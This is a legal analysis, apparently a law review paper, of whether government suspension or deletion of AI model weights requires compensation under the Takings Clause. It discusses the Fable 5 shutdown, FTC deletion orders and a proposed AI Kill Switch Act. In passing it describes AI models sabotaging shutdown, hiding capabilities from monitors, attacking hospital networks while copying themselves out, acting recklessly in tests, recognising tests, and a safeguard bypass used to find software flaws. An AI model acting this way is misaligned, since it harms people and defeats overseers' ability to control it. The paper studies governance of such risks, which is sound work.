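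It is doubtful that letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. A customer sends a question and receives an answer, but never sees the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat that exchange as a release of the model's technology. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) found the legal framework plausible on its face, but thought it fit the weights much better than remote use. He noted that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests existing law did not cover it.

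The two sides also disagreed about the danger. Amazon researchers had reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards that got the model to find software flaws. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said this made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic answered in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them too. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting its position.

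The government did not publish its evidence. On June 18, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick what facts the order was based on and whether other models had the same ability (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). The head of the department's export control bureau later told a House committee that no other agencies had formally reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

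### Whether the suspension was a taking

Anthropic would probably lose a claim for compensation, mainly because the suspension was short and the company kept its models. The weights stayed on its servers and the government did not take a copy, so a court would be unlikely to find a physical taking like the one in *Horne* and would apply the *Penn Central* factors instead. The government would also cite *Central Eureka*, since the gold mines in that case were closed for far longer.

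Anthropic still lost eighteen days of Fable 5's useful life, or about a tenth of it if a leading model has about six months before something better replaces it. But courts look at the owner's property as a whole, and the company could still sell access to its older models. After the government lifted the order, the forecasting firm FutureSearch raised its pessimistic estimate of Anthropic's valuation from about $627 billion to about $720 billion, while its median estimate stayed near $1.1 trillion. Even the pessimistic estimate implies a loss of only about 13 percent, far below losses that the Supreme Court has left uncompensated.

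Anthropic's best argument under *Penn Central* concerns its expectations, because the shutdown was hard to foresee. A person close to the company told Reuters that Anthropic had worked with the government to test Fable 5 and had received approval to deploy it. The shutdown came three days after the release, under criteria that nobody had published. The government would answer that it has restricted software exports on security grounds for decades. It could also quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that same month that the government should be able to block models that pose unacceptable risks.

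Lutnick's order barred only foreign nationals, so the government could argue that Anthropic chose to cut off its American customers and must bear that part of the loss. This argument is weak for the first few days, because the company could not have complied in 90 minutes any other way. In the bump-stock cases, Judge Smith rejected a similar argument about owners who had destroyed their property to avoid prosecution, but those owners had done only what the rule demanded. The government's argument could also get stronger over time, because a court might expect a company to find a way to check nationality within several months.

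The government would have difficulty proving public necessity. If other available models could find the same flaws, suspending Fable 5 made nobody much safer. A lesser measure also seems to have been available, because Anthropic fixed the problem without permanently withdrawing the model. It trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, although the filter also stops more harmless requests, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Officials would reply that they had asked for a lesser measure. A senior White House official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours," according to Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026).

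A court would probably need a trial to settle this dispute, as one did when timber owners challenged the Forest Service's account of a wildfire. It might also have to decide how far to trust the government's claims about security. Judges have already disagreed about that in a separate dispute over the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. A federal judge in California found that the label was retaliation for the company's public criticism (Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*). A divided panel of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held that security concerns justified excluding the company's models (Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). But the government would need the necessity defense only if Anthropic first showed that the suspension was a taking.

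Proving that Lutnick had exceeded his authority would neither win nor defeat Anthropic's case. Under *Darby*, an unlawful order can still be a taking if giving it was within the official's normal duties. Whether he had the authority matters more to another of the government's defenses, because if the 2018 Act did cover access to AI models, the government could argue that the Act had limited Anthropic's rights before the company trained its models. Courts accepted that argument in bump stock cases until *Cargill*.

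Negotiation ended the suspension before any of this reached a judge. Suing for compensation would have been risky because Anthropic wanted its models back and Lutnick could restrict the company again. The published terms contain nothing about compensation, and Anthropic has six years to sue in the Court of Federal Claims. Anthropic also promised the government a significant amount of computing power for testing and research. If officials had demanded that as a condition of lifting the order, Anthropic could have compared it to the raisins that the Hornes had to hand over. But the company presented it as part of a voluntary collaboration, and a voluntary contribution is not a taking.

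Nobody appears to have sued for compensation over the suspension. Legion LegalTech, a California company whose software relied on Anthropic's models, sued the government on June 23, asking a judge to cancel the order (Stanciuc's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026)). Its main claims were that the order went beyond what export control, emergency powers and administrative law allow (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026)). A customer like Legion would have a weaker takings claim than Anthropic because the order was directed at someone else, as in the case of the airport screening company Huntleigh.

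No one seems to have published an analysis of the suspension as a taking, either. Musser's article on AI and the Takings Clause appeared on the morning of June 12, a few hours before Lutnick's letter arrived, and is mostly about laws that make companies disclose trade secrets.

OpenAI would have an even weaker claim over its GPT-5.6 model. The government asked the company to limit the model to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*), and OpenAI released it only to approved customers. A company that agrees to a request usually hasn't lost anything to a government order. OpenAI could argue that it had no real choice after just seeing what happened to Anthropic, but it would need evidence of an actual threat.

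### TikTok's takings claim

The court case closest to these questions is about TikTok. In April 2024 Congress gave ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, a choice between selling the app to an owner not controlled by a foreign adversary and losing the American market. TikTok sued within weeks, arguing mainly that the law violated its right to free speech, but also that the law took its property without compensation because it would destroy its American business.

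The D.C. Circuit rejected the takings claim in *TikTok v. Garland* in December 2024. The judges held that the law did not deprive TikTok of all economic value, because ByteDance could sell the whole business or just the American part. TikTok had argued that a sale was impractical, and a main obstacle was China's restrictions on exporting technology such as TikTok's recommendation algorithm. The judges answered that China, not Congress, had created that obstacle, and that TikTok had other valuable assets to sell, including its brand and large user base.

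The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025 but considered only the free speech challenge. A year later, ByteDance handed control of the American business to a new venture and kept a stake of just under 20 percent. The deal supports the judges' view that the business could keep much of its value under new owners.

The decision gives the government limited help with AI models. The judges found that TikTok still had something to sell, so they did not have to decide whether national security would excuse the government from paying for a total loss. An order to sell a model to an approved buyer would resemble TikTok's case, but an order to delete the weights would leave the lab with no model to sell. An American lab could also argue that it had less reason than a Chinese-controlled company to expect such treatment, because governments have long restricted foreign ownership and trade on security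 grounds.

### Models deleted on the FTC's orders

The FTC has required companies to delete algorithms since 2019, when it ordered Cambridge Analytica to destroy data the firm had deceptively collected from Facebook users and any algorithms that came from that data. Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had filed for bankruptcy and did not contest the case.

Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, settled with the FTC in 2021. The Commission alleged that the company had misled users about when it would apply facial recognition to their photos, and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. Everalbum had also used customers' photos to help develop its own facial recognition technology. It agreed to delete the models and algorithms it had developed with those photos, and the photos of former users.

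The following year WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, settled a case about a weight-loss app for children as young as eight. The government alleged that the company had collected children's personal information without their parents' permission. WW paid a $1.5 million penalty and agreed to destroy the data and any algorithms derived from it. The Commission later reached settlements on similar terms with other companies, including Amazon's doorbell camera company, Ring, in 2023 and the antivirus company Avast in 2024.

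These orders are weak precedent for deleting a dangerous model without payment. The companies consented, except for Cambridge Analytica, which did not defend itself. A company that settles with the Commission normally gives up its right to challenge the order in court, so no judge had to consider whether deletion was a taking. The models were also worth far less than a leading AI model is today, and the companies had good reason to give them up and avoid a long legal dispute.

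The Commission also had a different reason for ordering deletion. It wanted to stop companies from profiting from data they had no right to use in that way, and it would have objected to Everalbum's models even if they had been safe. This is closer to making a thief give up what he bought with stolen money than to abating a nuisance. The reasoning does not cover a lab that trained a dangerous model on lawfully obtained data.

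The case against the drugstore chain Rite Aid is a partial exception, because the FTC objected to what the technology did to people. For years Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to spot suspected shoplifters. In December 2023 the FTC alleged that the system had wrongly flagged thousands of customers, and that employees had followed, searched or accused some of them. But its complaint was that Rite Aid had failed to take reasonable precautions, such as testing the system's accuracy. The company accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance and agreed to delete the images it had collected and any models built from them.

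Rite Aid therefore gives the government an example of deletion after a model harmed people, though another company could say that Rite Aid agreed to the deletion. The older settlements suggest that a government that could not prove a model was dangerous might instead look for legal violations in how the lab gathered its training data. If it found a serious one, it could describe deletion as a remedy for the lab's wrongdoing. A court would still have to decide whether destroying a model worth billions was a fair response to a violation that affected a small part of its data.

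### Emergency orders under the AI Kill Switch Act

A bill in Congress would give the government clearer authority to shut down an AI system. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on July 23, 2026 (Office of Rep. Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026)). The draft text of the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require some companies to be able to cut off users and shut down their AI systems. It would initially cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from an AI system that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop.

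The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents include an AI system sabotaging an instruction to shut it down, hiding its capabilities from a monitoring system, or unintentionally causing ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident. A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and could petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days, but asking the Secretary would not suspend the order. Disobeying the order could cost up to $20 million a day.

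The bill would probably not have authorized the order against Fable 5. It mostly concerns systems that act against their developers' intentions, while the worry about Fable 5 was that people could get around its safeguards. The bill also excludes what happens during structured testing.

The bill does not provide for compensation, but it requires the company to preserve the model weights after an order. That makes the law easier to defend, since the company would keep its property and could use it again. A court would probably judge an ordinary shutdown under *Penn Central*, as it would the suspension of Fable 5. A long shutdown would be a harder case, and the bill allows for one because it sets no expiry date for orders. The Atlantic Council proposed that emergency orders expire after 30 days unless the government renews them with new evidence, which would also reduce the losses that owners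 could claim.

The Supreme Court held in *Monsanto* that owners can still sue under the Tucker Act when a law doesn't provide compensation, unless Congress clearly withdraws that right. Musser suggests that lawmakers include a way to settle claims in disclosure laws, such as the arbitration that pesticide makers had to use before going to court over their trade secrets. This would suit shutdown orders too, since a specialist could probably estimate a model's lost revenue faster than a court.

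Compensation might also affect whether companies report problems, as with poultry farmers and bird flu. The bill would require companies to report an incident within 15 days of learning about it, even though a report could lead to a shutdown. It relies on penalties of up to $2 million a day instead of compensation, and these will work only if the government can discover incidents that companies hide.

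## What separates the owners who were paid from those who were not

No court has ruled on AI models, so the best guide is how courts have treated owners of other property. The table starts with the owners who won. It leaves out TikTok because its owner could still sell the business.

| Case | Source of the danger | Imminent? | Loss coming anyway? | Government use of the property? | Owner at fault? | Compensation? |
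|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mitchell v. Harmony* (1852), trader's wagons and goods | War | No | No | Yes | No | Yes, from the officer |
| *Russell* (1871), steamboats | War | Yes, according to the Army | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cebu fuel (1951) | War | Not when the Army took it | Yes, by the end | Yes | No | Yes |
| *Armstrong* (1960), liens on navy boats | None | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| *Horne* (2015), raisins | None | No | No | Yes, for a market program | No | Growers escaped the fine |
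| Florida citrus trees (2000s) | Disease nearby | Disputed | Disputed | No | No | Yes, helped by a statute |
| *Lucas* (1992), beachfront lots | Planned houses, according to the state | No | No | No | No | Yes, in a settlement |
| Bump stocks (2018 order) | Misuse by others | No | No | No | No | Undecided |
| *Surocco* (1853), house and goods | City fire | Yes | House yes, goods no | No | No | No |
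| *Bowditch* (1880), fixtures and goods | City fire | Yes | Not established | No | No | No |
| *McDonough* (2025), grass and timber | Wildfire | Not decided | Owners could not disprove it | No | No | No |
| *Caltex* (1952), oil terminals | War | Yes | Probably | No | No | No |
| *El-Shifa* (2004), factory | The factory, according to the President | Not decided | No | No | Not decided | No |
| *Baker* (2023), house | Fugitive | Yes | No | No | No | No |
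| *Pena* (2025), print shop | Fugitive | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| *Hadley* (2025), house | Fugitive who was never there | No | No | No | No | No |
| *Miller* (1928), cedars | Rust the trees carried | Each spring | No | No | No | Only $100 for removal |
| *Mugler* (1887), brewery | Owner's brewing | No | No | No | Only after the ban | No |
| *Hadacheck* (1915), brickyard | Owner's brickmaking | Ongoing | No | No | Harmful use, but lawful at first | No |
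| *North American Cold Storage* (1908), poultry | The food, according to inspectors | Yes | No | No | If the food was bad | Only if the food was sound |
| *Central Eureka* (1958), gold mines | Wartime shortage | No | No | No | No | No |
| *AmeriSource* (2008), drugs | The pharmacy's crimes | No | No | Held as evidence | No | No |
| *O'Donnell* (2025), cars | None | No | No | City sold one for scrap | Unpaid tickets, some not the owner's | No |

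These cases show which facts have mattered when somebody contested the duty to pay, but they are not a representative sample. Lawyers remember them because they were hard, and the table leaves out the ordinary condemnations in which the government pays without much argument.

### Which facts track the outcomes

Government use is the best predictor of whether an owner was paid. In the first five cases, officials used the property for the government or demanded it for that purpose, and the owner won each time. The government had to pay even when its need was urgent, as in *Russell*, where the Army said it badly needed the steamboats.

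AmeriSource and O'Donnell both lost under a broad police-power rule, even though officials had kept or sold their property. O'Donnell's case is hard to describe as pure law enforcement. Sotomayor, in her statement in the Supreme Court's October order list, cited an estimate that Chicago's forfeiture scheme helped it collect $264 million from traffic tickets in 2016, or 7 percent of its operating budget. Merrill thinks forfeitures meant to fund the police may one day count as takings, and notes that five justices voiced strong concerns about civil forfeiture in a 2024 case.

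Two sets of owners received money although the government never used their property. Florida's legislature had promised to pay for the citrus trees, and South Carolina bought Lucas's lots after he won in the Supreme Court. An owner whose property the government destroys or restricts but does not use has therefore needed another basis for payment, such as a statute that promises it or a total loss of the land's value.

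An owner's harmful use of the property counts heavily against payment. Mugler and Hadacheck each lost most of the value of a business that was lawful when he started it, but neither was paid, because the business itself created the danger. In the poultry case, the owner's claim depended on whether the food was actually bad.

An imminent threat matters much more when the property itself is harmless. A fire chief or a police commander needs an emergency to justify wrecking somebody's house, but Kansas did not need one to close a brewery. Likewise, the government would need an emergency to destroy an AI model if it relied on necessity, but not if it called the model a nuisance.

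Pacific Legal Foundation, a law firm that represents property owners, puts more weight on whether the property would have been lost anyway. Its brief supporting Pena took up the argument of Judges Elrod and Oldham that the Supreme Court has excused payment only for doomed property. The cases only partly support this. The last of the fuel on Cebu was as doomed as the terminals in Manila, and the government had to pay for it. Nobody established that Bowditch's building would have burned. The firm also did not mention the infected factory in Cuba, which no fire or enemy was about to reach.

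Being innocent has rarely been enough to get an owner paid. Every owner who was paid was innocent, but so were ten of the fifteen in the rows from *Surocco* down. The size of the loss is also a poor predictor of payment. As Pacific Legal Foundation complained, the government must pay for putting a half-inch cable on a building's roof, yet Pena received nothing for more than $60,000 of damage.

### Three theories of when payment is due

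Merrill would replace the Court's list of exceptions with a single test based on the words "public use." In his view, the Constitution requires the government to pay when it forces an owner to give up a specific asset as a component of a publicly authorized project, but not when it takes property for any other reason.

He illustrates this with *Russell*, where the Army needed the steamboats, and *Caltex*, where it only wanted to keep the oil terminals from Japan.

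One objection is that the government sometimes has to pay for property it destroys. In *Pumpelly v. Green Bay Company* (1871), a dam permanently flooded a man's land, and the Supreme Court thought it would be strange if the government could avoid paying because it had ruined the land instead of using it. Merrill answers that the dam could not work without flooding the land, so the land was part of the project. Highway builders likewise demolish the houses they condemn. This is a good answer, but it does not give a reason to pay for the bump stocks, because the agency wanted them gone and had no project that needed them. Congress had not authorized the order either, and Merrill treats unauthorized acts by officials as torts, not takings. Judge Smith nonetheless let the owners' claims continue.

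Merrill also addresses governments that acquire something useful while claiming to prevent harm. He suggests using the test that courts apply to conditions on building permits, which requires the burden on the owner to be connected to the harm and roughly proportional to it. If it isn't, the court would treat the regulation as an attempt to avoid paying. An order to delete a model worth $10 billion would probably pass if the model threatened $20 billion of expected harm, and fail if it threatened $100 million. But judges would then have to estimate the odds of a catastrophe, which Merrill's simpler principle had seemed to let them avoid.

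Joseph Sax, a law professor, proposed a different test in a 1964 article. He thought the government should pay when it acquires resources for its own enterprises, such as an army or a road network, but not when it settles a conflict between private parties. He argued that officials are more likely to treat an owner unfairly when the government stands to gain. *Miller* fits this theory very well, because Virginia chose between cedar owners and apple growers and acquired nothing for itself.

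*Central Eureka* fits Sax's reasoning badly. The gold mine owners lost, but under that reasoning they had a strong claim if Justice Harlan was right that the government closed the mines to obtain their miners. *Caltex* is also hard to fit, since the Army was not settling a dispute between neighbors and did not gain an oil terminal.

The two theories could give different answers about AI. Suppose the government ran its own AI project and deleted a private lab's model partly to keep its lead. Sax's concern about self-interested officials would favor paying the lab. Merrill's principle would help the lab less, because the government would not be using the lab's model in its own project. His proportionality test might still expose the pretext, however.

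Richard Epstein, another law professor, argued for giving owners more protection in his 1985 book *Takings*. He reasoned that the government has no greater rights against an owner than the citizens it represents, so it may act without paying only to stop something that would be a wrong between neighbors, such as fouling their air or selling them poison. *North American Cold Storage* fits this rule well because selling rotten poultry wrongs the buyer. By the same reasoning, an inspector who destroys sound poultry wrongs the seller. Epstein would also treat torts by officials as takings, but Merrill says courts have shown no interest in making that change.

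Epstein's theory is hard to reconcile with *Mugler*, because an ordinary brewery did no wrong to its neighbors, and even harder to reconcile with *Baker* and *Pena*, where the owners had wronged nobody. *Lucas* comes closest to it, since the Court asked whether the neighbors or the state could have stopped Lucas by suing him. If courts adopted Epstein's view, a lab with a safe model that criminals had misused would have a much better claim than it has now.

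Merrill's theory describes what courts do better than the other two, which is not very surprising, since he derived it from the practice of paying compensation. It is less persuasive as a reason not to pay somebody like Pena. Merrill says that emergencies leave no time for officials and owners to bargain, but they can still agree on a price afterward. He himself notes that an 1882 New York statute compensated owners whose buildings the city destroyed to stop a fire, on the same basis as owners of condemned land.

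### How compensation changes incentives

A government that does not have to pay for the property it destroys may destroy too much of it. National Review's *When the Police Wreck Your Home by Mistake* (2024) makes this argument about the police, saying they have less reason for restraint when their agencies do not pay for the damage. It adds that unpredictable costs are no excuse for not paying, because insurers routinely price such risks.

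The opposite worry, which also appears in the fire cases, is that officials would hesitate to act if the government had to pay. Merrill shares this worry, but Lee answers that officials would not be paying with their own money.

Some evidence supports Lee's answer. *How Governments Pay* (Schwartz 2019) summarizes Schwartz's earlier study of 81 law enforcement agencies, which found that plaintiffs in civil rights and related suits won more than $735 million over six years. Officers personally paid 0.02 percent of that, or about $147,000 in total. Those suits were about misconduct, not takings, but an officer is unlikely to pay more for damage that everyone agrees was lawful.

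The same figure weakens the argument that having to pay compensation restrains officials. An officer who won't pay either way has little financial reason to use fewer tear gas canisters. Compensation would change behavior only if the cost fell on someone who could change the department's tactics, such as a police chief with a fixed budget. Schwartz notes that scholars have debated for decades whether financial penalties improve government conduct, so neither side can be very confident. The officials who would order an AI model deleted might respond more than a patrol officer would, because a bill for billions of dollars would get the attention of the Treasury and Congress.

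Merrill mentions another argument against paying owners, that they already benefit through lower insurance premiums. If fire crews can demolish a few houses quickly, fewer houses burn overall and everyone's premium falls. The argument works only if the insurer also covers the demolished house. Lower premiums do little for people like Baker, whose insurer would not cover damage by the police.

The main worry about compensating the maker of something dangerous is that guaranteed payment would reward building it. Suppose a lab can spend $1 billion to train a model worth $3 billion, but there is an 80 percent chance that the model will prove dangerous and the government will delete it. Without compensation, the lab can expect to get back 20 percent of $3 billion, or $600 million, which is less than it spends, so it should not train the model. If the government promised to pay $3 billion for a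 deleted model, the lab would make a $2 billion profit whether or not the model was deleted, and would have no financial reason to make it safer.

Paying only the lab's costs would not solve the problem. The lab would keep its 20 percent chance of $3 billion and get its $1 billion back the other 80 percent of the time, for an expected profit of $400 million. The example overstates what the lab would receive, because just compensation normally means market value, and buyers would pay much less for a model they knew was dangerous. But if the danger were still disputed when the government acted, the market price might hardly reflect it.

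The best evidence that owners respond to such payments comes from farms. Virginia's apple growers saw this when they paid for wild cedars. The repeated bird flu payments are weaker evidence, because some of those farms may just have been unlucky. A lab has more control over its model than a farmer has over wild birds, so payments could affect a lab's behavior more.

Refusing all payment would discourage labs from reporting dangers, as it would discourage farmers from reporting sick birds. A small payment for prompt reporting might help. In the example above, a lab promised $200 million for a deleted model would still expect to lose $240 million, so the promise would not make the project worthwhile. But it would give a lab that had already trained the model some reason to report a problem. The payment alone would not persuade a lab that thought it could hide the danger and earn $3 billion,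 so the government would also need inspections and heavy penalties.

None of this justifies refusing to pay bystanders. Vicki Baker could not have made her house less attractive to a kidnapper by taking more care, and paying her would not encourage anyone to build something dangerous. If courts cared mainly about incentives, they would treat her much better than the maker of a dangerous product, but most federal appeals courts that have considered police damage would also deny her compensation.

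## Closing a lab or deleting its weights: five situations

Suppose an American lab has spent $2 billion training a model, and investors value the whole company at $200 billion. It keeps three copies of the weights: one running in its own data center in California, one on rented chips in an allied country, and one on encrypted drives in a vault with no network connection. It trained the model lawfully and also sells access to older models. Whether the government would owe the lab money depends on why officials act and what they do to each copy. No court has decided a case like this, so the odds here are rough guesses.

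If the government deletes all three copies, the lab loses its whole new model, but that is only 1 percent of the company's value if the model is valued at what it cost, or 10 percent if it was worth ten times that. Whether the lab gets paid could depend on which comparison the court chooses. If the deletion is a per se taking, like the raisin program in *Horne*, the government must pay the market value of the weights no matter how much the lab has left, unless an exception applies. Under *Penn Central*, the court would probably compare the loss with the whole company. The Supreme Court has denied payment to an owner who lost more than 90 percent, which for this lab would be over $180 billion. The lab would therefore ask the court to consider the weights alone, citing Judge Smith's ruling for Slide Fire that the total-loss rule can apply to intangible property.

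The government would be less likely to owe compensation if it sealed the weights instead of deleting them, because a lab that still had its files would have a harder time proving a physical taking.

The value of the weights also doesn't divide evenly among the copies. If officials wipe one copy and the lab restores it from another, the lab loses some time, not a third of $2 billion. If they wipe the last copy, the lab loses the full value of the weights.

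### Separating the weights from the rest of the lab

Lawsuits over misused data now sometimes end with the destruction of whatever the defendant built from it. *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) calls this remedy new and points out that data is valuable partly because people can build models with it. The data and the model are different assets, and a court can order the destruction of one without the other. A lab with a dangerous model and harmless data would want a court to treat them separately.

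Even if an exception lets the government destroy the weights without paying, it should not cover everything else the lab owns. The office building is not dangerous. The chips can run any software, so if officials could erase them but crush them instead, they destroy harmless property. The older models may be safe even if the new one is not. In the Chicago poultry case, the Supreme Court let inspectors destroy bad food but strongly doubted that they could shut the whole warehouse.

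The training code and the lab's records of how it made the model are harder to classify. Anyone with those records, the data and enough chips could train the model again, probably for less than $2 billion. If the weights are too dangerous to exist, the government has a fair argument for locking up the code and records too. Its argument for destroying them is weaker, because nobody can use them to recreate the model without spending a great deal of money.

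A case about flooding in Houston shows how a court might price the separate losses. In the 1940s the Army Corps of Engineers built two dams to protect the city's downtown. When Hurricane Harvey struck in 2017, the water behind them flooded private land and homes upstream. The Federal Circuit's *Ablan v. United States* (2025) held that the government had taken a permanent right to flood the land and had to pay for it. The owners could recover separately for ruined buildings and belongings. But the court refused to compensate a landlord for lost rent, or other owners for the cost of living elsewhere.

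By the same reasoning, if the government owed the lab for everything it destroyed, it would pay separately for the chips and the weights, but not for the income the lab had hoped to earn from subscriptions. Some of that income would still count indirectly, because a buyer would consider it when deciding what to offer for the weights.

### An enemy is about to capture the weights

During a war, enemy troops approach the foreign city where the lab rents chips, and American forces wipe the machines an hour before the enemy arrives. The government would rely on *Caltex* and would almost certainly win. The lab would also have little to claim. Unlike the oil terminals in Manila, weights can be copied home over a network before the originals are erased, and this lab already has two other copies. If the soldiers also wrecked the machines, the data center's owner would lose more than the lab and,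 like the oil companies, would probably go unpaid.

A wartime enemy might also try to capture the weights by hacking. Suppose its hackers have broken into the lab's network in California. The military expects them to copy the model within hours and orders the lab to delete all three copies. The government would argue that *Caltex* covers any imminent capture, whether by troops or by hackers.

The lab's best answer is that it could have unplugged the servers. The hackers could not reach the drives in the vault, so wiping them protected nothing. The government might reply that the enemy had agents inside the company who could open the vault, and a court would want evidence of that. The court would also ask whether the hackers had already finished copying the model. If they had, only the enemy would still have it after the lab's copies were deleted.

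The chance of payment is perhaps one in fifty for the copy abroad and one in three for the copy in the vault. Judges are reluctant to second-guess commanders during a war, as the owners of the Sudanese factory found. Otherwise the chance for the vault copy would be higher.

### A model is attacking systems now

In the second situation, the copy in California has started breaking into hospital networks without instructions and is trying to copy itself onto outside machines. Federal officers enter the data center and destroy the servers running it. The government can rely on two grounds that usually arose separately in the older cases. There is an emergency, as in the fire cases, and the property itself is the source of the danger, as the spoiled food was in Chicago.

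The lab would do better to challenge the officers' method than to deny the danger. The officers could have cut the network connection, revoked the passwords and keys that let the model reach other systems, or switched off the power. Any of these would have stopped that copy without destroying the lab's property. A fire chief has no such option, because a house left standing in the fire's path is fuel.

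The government's defense doesn't automatically fail when a lesser measure was available, because the U.S. Court of Federal Claims required only a reasonable response in the *TrinCo* litigation. But ignoring a switch that officials could easily have used would be hard to call reasonable. In the same litigation, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit relied on a Texas case, *Steele v. City of Houston*, in which police had fired incendiary devices into a house to drive out escaped convicts. The Texas Supreme Court held that "mere convenience will not suffice" and that the city had offered little proof of necessity.

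Isolation could still fail if the model had taken over the controls staff would use to disconnect it, or if it were running on hundreds of machines that nobody could tell apart from clean ones. Destroying some servers could then be reasonable, even if a few turned out to be clean. Other customers with files on those servers would be in much the same position as Carlos Pena, and under Bennett's reasoning they would probably get no compensation.

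None of this would justify destroying the drives in the vault, which played no part in the attack. Investigators might need that copy to work out how the model behaves and where it has gone. The emergency may also be over once officers have isolated the running copy. If they delete the remaining weights three weeks later, the government will have to show that the model is a nuisance, because it can no longer argue that it had to act immediately.

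If copies of the model have escaped and are already running in several countries, or if criminals have a close imitation, deleting the lab's copies may make nobody safer. Musser notes that outsiders can train a smaller model to reproduce a larger one's behavior using only the larger model's answers, so a lab's customers may have something similar without ever having seen the weights.

The lab could also argue from *Ablan* that the necessity defense fails because people have been predicting out-of-control AI for years, though this is not a very good argument. The Federal Circuit rejected the defense in *Ablan* partly because Harvey was not an "unforeseeable exigency." When the Corps planned its dams, it bought only part of the land that a severe storm would flood, because it expected to save more in interest than it would lose in damages. It knew that it would one day have to flood the rest.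 But fires are foreseeable too, and *Ablan* did not reject the firebreak rule. The government lost largely because it had built a system that would flood particular owners' land to protect other people's. The lab's argument would be stronger if officials had written a plan years earlier to sacrifice its data center whenever a nearby one came under attack.

The lab would have perhaps one chance in twenty of being paid for the servers running the attack. If officials deleted the vault copy after the danger had passed, the lab's chance of being paid for that copy might be one in four. That claim would still be difficult because an attack on hospitals is good evidence that the model is a nuisance.

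### What evidence of danger might look like

Events in 2026 suggest what evidence each side would use. Anthropic, Meta and Google acknowledged that their models had entered real organizations' systems during security tests. In four cases that Anthropic disclosed, testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had given the models internet access. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

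A government lawyer would start with the records of what the model did, which are much better evidence than a forecast, and then read the company's own assessment to the judge. The lab would blame the faulty setup and show that it had fixed the problem. Replaying the incident can test that excuse. When the UK AI Security Institute replayed an attack from one of its own tests, the model did not attack less often when told that its target was a real and unrelated person. If a lab's model behaved that way, the lab could not easily blame a misunderstanding.

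These incidents would not prove that anyone needed to delete a model. They happened during tests, and in the British case the Institute reported no harm. The companies also kept their models, which a lab could cite as evidence that better isolation and retraining are enough. The government would answer that the next failure might be worse.

### Congress orders existing models deleted

In the third situation, Congress acts without any attack. It bans every model that scores above a threshold on a test of dangerous abilities, and gives owners ninety days to delete any they already have. The lab trained its model a year before the law passed. Congress has clear authority to pass the ban, so the lab cannot repeat the argument that reopened the bump-stock cases.

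The government would say it is protecting the public and acquiring nothing. It would cite *Mugler*, the warning in *Lucas* about movable goods, and the Federal Circuit's broad language in *AmeriSource*, the case about the expired drugs. The lab would reply that an order to destroy property or face prosecution is a physical taking, as Judge Smith held for the bump-stock owners, and that no law limited its rights when it trained the model. Even *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), which favors restricting dangerous models, acknowledges that a lab's investment in a model may entitle it to compensation.

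The Houston flood cases help the lab here. In *Milton*, an earlier case from the same storm, the Federal Circuit rejected the government's claim that people hold their property subject to a federal police power. It said that property is not open to "unbridled, uncompensated qualification under the police power." The court repeated the point in *Ablan* and added that Congress cannot legislate away the duty to pay for what the government takes.

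The government has not fully accepted this. The court refused to rehear *Ablan* in April 2026. In July, the U.S. Solicitor General's *Application for a Further Extension of Time* (2026) told the Supreme Court that officials were still discussing the ruling's consequences, including with the Department of War. The Supreme Court's docket for *United States, Applicant v. Christina Banker, et al* (2026) shows that the Chief Justice gave the government until September 4 to seek review.

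These rulings are hard to reconcile with *AmeriSource*, which came from the same court. The government would argue that the flood cases concern land and public works, while deleting a banned model is law enforcement. The lab would argue that the language in *Milton* has no such limit. Neither flood case overruled *AmeriSource*, so a trial judge would have to decide which line of cases the deletion more closely resembles. The flood cases give the lab a better chance than it would have under *AmeriSource* alone.

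The government could avoid that argument by proving that the model was a nuisance, since the court in *Ablan* left the nuisance exception in place. Under *Lucas*, the government would have to show more than that the model crossed the new law's threshold.

The test might also be unreliable. Suppose it has 100 tasks, the law bans any model that completes at least half of them, and the lab's model completes 52. A model that succeeds half the time on tasks like these would usually score between 40 and 60 by luck, so a score of 52 is weak evidence that the model belongs above the line. A score of 95 would be much harder for the lab to dispute. Scores could also vary because different testers may give the model different tools or more attempts. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the British replays but more often said that they were being tested, so it is unclear whether they had become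 safer or had only learned to recognize a test.

Both sides would call experts, and a judge would probably let them all testify. The *TrinCo* owners tried to exclude two of the government's wildfire experts, arguing that their opinions were subjective and that they had not published scientific work. The U.S. Court of Federal Claims let them testify because they had long experience and had studied the evidence in detail. Vague terms such as "extreme fire behavior" affected how much weight their opinions deserved, not whether the judge could consider them. A court that required settled science might have to exclude almost every expert on AI testing, because the field is young and has few agreed standards.

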